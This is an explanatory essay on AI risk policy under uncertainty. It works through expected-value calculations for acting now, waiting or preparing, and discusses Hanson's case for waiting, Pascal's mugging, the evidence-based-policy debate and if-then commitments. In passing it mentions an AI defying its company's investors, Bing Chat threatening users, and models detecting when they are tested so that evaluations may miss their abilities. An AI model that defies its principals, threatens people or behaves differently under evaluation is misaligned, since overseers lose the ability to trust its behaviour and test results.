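A simple calculation can show when waiting is the better policy. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and a disaster would cause a loss of 100. Acting now would avert a fifth of that loss, or 20. The expected net benefit of acting now is the probability of the disaster times 20, minus 1, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. At 10%, the net benefit is 0.10 × 20 − 1 = 1.

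People who wait until they know the truth pay for the precaution only if they need it, but it may do less good by then. Suppose the probability is 10%. If the precaution can avert only 5% of the loss after the wait, waiting is worth 0.10 × (5 − 1) = 0.4. If it can still avert 15%, waiting is worth 0.10 × (15 − 1) = 1.4, which is more than acting now.

| Probability of the disaster | Act now | Wait, and avert 5% | Wait, and avert 15% |
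|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 7 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

Two people who both put the probability at 10% can therefore disagree about waiting because they disagree about how quickly the precaution becomes less effective. At that probability, acting now and waiting are equally good if the later precaution averts 11% of the loss. If people will learn the truth in ten years, waiting is better only if the precaution loses less than about 6% of its effect each year.

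The calculation favors waiting because it assumes that the truth will become clear in time. If there is a 30% chance that it won't, and people who are still waiting do nothing, the value of waiting falls from 1.4 to 0.98, just below the value of acting now.

### The case that waiting costs little

The economist Robin Hanson argues for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* He expects AI to develop like most earlier technologies, with many competing suppliers and gradual improvement, so people can mostly deal with problems as they appear. If an AI that scheduled a firm's taxis stopped sending them to the right places, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a company might defy its investors, but human managers sometimes do that too, and existing safeguards usually work.

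Hanson has two reasons to think later work will achieve more. First, people have usually learned to control a technology by studying in detail how it performs concrete tasks, which they cannot do before it exists. Second, money set aside today can be invested, and at a real return of 5% a year it could pay for about 2.7 times as much research in 20 years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he allows for exceptions but wants an argument that early work has special leverage.

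Hanson accepts that early work on AI risk would be valuable if AI progress were unusually "lumpy", with a few breakthroughs putting one team's system far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky expects something like this, but Hanson thinks it would be very unusual in the history of innovation. He is puzzled by people who reject Yudkowsky's scenario but still consider AI risk urgent.

One answer is that even gradual progress can move faster than institutions can adapt. Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years to set up retraining programs and better unemployment insurance, so help will come too late if they wait for mass layoffs. And no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy, so the liability insurance Hanson relies on to cover accidents would not cover that one.

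Hanson's point about detail is stronger, though it supports less delay now than it once did. Researchers can now study AI agents that do real work, which they once could only imagine. Someone who accepts his argument could reasonably fund tests of these agents while refusing to fund speculation about machines that nobody knows how to build.

### What it costs to act wrongly

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. For example, a legislature might require safety tests only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. If cheaper models later became just as dangerous, companies that had already paid to comply might defend the old rule.

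Sarma and colleagues list other drawbacks of regulation that are easy to overlook. Large companies can afford lawyers and paperwork that would ruin a startup, so a badly designed rule may protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Restrictions can also hinder the use of AI for defense and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost that way. Sarma and colleagues warn that people could justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

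Money spent on a future danger can't be spent on present ones. Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people. A police force that moves its only AI specialist from fraud to long-range planning may leave today's victims without help.

People who raise a false alarm may also lose credibility. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from late 2025, suggests that a crash in AI investment might make the claim that AGI is imminent less credible and so hurt effective altruism's reputation, though its author thought it was too early to tell. Some of its arguments have aged badly, such as the claim that businesses could do little of value with generative AI. But if a crash came, people who warned about AGI could still lose their audience, even if they had given it only a modest chance of arriving soon.

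A commenter replied that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade would justify the movement's current work. Others objected that the same money might achieve more in another field, such as nuclear disarmament, and that some AI safety work could increase the danger. One noted that some effective altruists had given money to an organization that became a commercial AI developer, while others had paid lobbyists to push for a pause in AI development. At least one of these decisions was probably a mistake, and possibly both were.

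The possibility of doing harm changes the earlier calculation a lot. Suppose the precaution has a one in three chance of backfiring and adding 10 to the loss. It then averts 10 on average instead of 20, and if the forecast probability is 10%, it is worth no more than it costs. People therefore need some confidence that the precaution will help before they act on a 10% forecast.

### Why 10% is not Pascal's mugging

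Skeptics sometimes say that people who act to prevent unlikely catastrophes are falling for "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, devised by Yudkowsky, a stranger asks you for $10 and says he will use magic to save a quadrillion lives in return. If you give this a one in a trillion chance of being true, paying him saves 1,000 lives on average. If you think his claim is too unlikely to justify paying, he can promise to save more lives.

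The reasoning has clearly gone wrong, although philosophers disagree about where. Some would ignore extremely small probabilities, and others would limit how much any outcome can count. Still others would lower the probability as the number of lives promised grows, because very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many. Paying also seems no more likely to save those lives than to end them, since a stranger with magical powers might just as well punish people who pay.

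The Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to a 10% chance. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would avert a fifth of the loss. At a 10% chance, it is worth taking if the loss is more than $50. At one in a trillion, the loss has to be more than $5 trillion, so the decision depends entirely on a number that the mugger can make up. People routinely insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than 10%, and this isn't considered a case of Pascal's mugging. Evidence can also raise or lower a 10% forecast, whereas the mugger offers nothing to check.

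But the decision to act should depend on the chance that the action makes a difference, which can be far below the chance that transformative AI arrives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it arrives soon, a 10% chance that it then causes a disaster, and a one in a million chance that a particular project would prevent that disaster. The project's overall chance of preventing a disaster is then one in 100 million. If its supporters justify it by the trillions of people who might live in the future, the complaint about Pascal's mugging is much more reasonable.

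### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should meet a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering the evidence they need. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission, after nine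 successful ones had helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation, and they complain that five of the 17 researchers had not disclosed ties to AI companies. These facts are a reason to check the researchers' argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The tobacco comparison is imperfect, because cigarettes were already killing people when the industry asked for more proof, while much of the AI debate is about systems that do not exist yet.

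Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what companies may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. The researchers accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. They propose 15 such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the only one the United States had fully adopted by February 2025 was a government institute to study AI.

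They expect the objection that the rules would burden companies, and answer that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. They also expect the objection that the information might lead to stricter rules later, and answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Their first answer is weaker for small companies, which have made no such promises, though a rule could exempt them.

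Bommasani and a larger group came much closer to this position in July 2025. They acknowledged that people, including those in the tobacco industry, had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they disclosed several of their own ties to companies. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about safety, monitor harms and protect independent researchers. The two groups now largely agree that governments should produce evidence, though they may still disagree about how much evidence governments need before restricting what companies can build.

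### Measures for people who disagree

People can also prepare now and decide later. Suppose spending 0.2 on tests, expert staff and a detailed plan would let a later precaution avert 15% of the loss instead of 5%. At a probability of 10%, preparing and then waiting is worth 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, compared with 1 for acting at once and 0.4 for waiting unprepared. With these numbers, preparing is best for anyone whose probability is between 2% and about 13%. For someone at 40%, acting at once is still better.

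Experts can agree on what to measure long before they agree on when transformative AI will arrive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, asks policymakers to make leading developers more transparent and to set up reporting systems that generate evidence. Sarma and colleagues particularly want companies to track how much of their AI research is done by AI. They admit that a company may not want to share these figures unless its competitors do too.

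Another option is an "if-then" commitment, a promise made in advance to take certain steps if AI reaches a certain level of ability. Suppose a company promises to pay for much stronger security if its AI can break into well-defended networks. A skeptic who gives this a 2% chance can support the promise because it will probably cost almost nothing, and a forecaster who gives it 40% can support it because the company may well need the protection. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, though most such efforts remain voluntary.

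Choosing a good trigger is difficult. If someone had picked "AI writes 90% of a leading company's code", Anthropic would already have set it off, whether or not its progress had sped up. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional exams and reached other remarkable milestones without much change in policy. They suggest that triggers should start a reassessment instead of an automatic response. One of their examples is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Tests can also fail to show that a trigger has been reached, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

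Sarma and colleagues also recommend steps that would be useful no matter when transformative AI arrives, such as hiring technical experts into government and building the capacity to evaluate AI systems. They compare this to defense planning, in which officials prepare for a plausible attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. But strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if timelines are short, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs mainly if they are long.

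People may still disagree about a measure that works on any timeline. Supporters of a pause in AI development can argue that it would help whether the danger is two years away or twenty, but a skeptic would be giving up new medicines and economic growth to avoid a danger they don't expect. Hiring government experts is much cheaper, so skeptics have less reason to object. But if the heads of some AI companies are right that AGI is one to four years away, many preparations will not be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise starting immediately with the ones that can be finished quickly.
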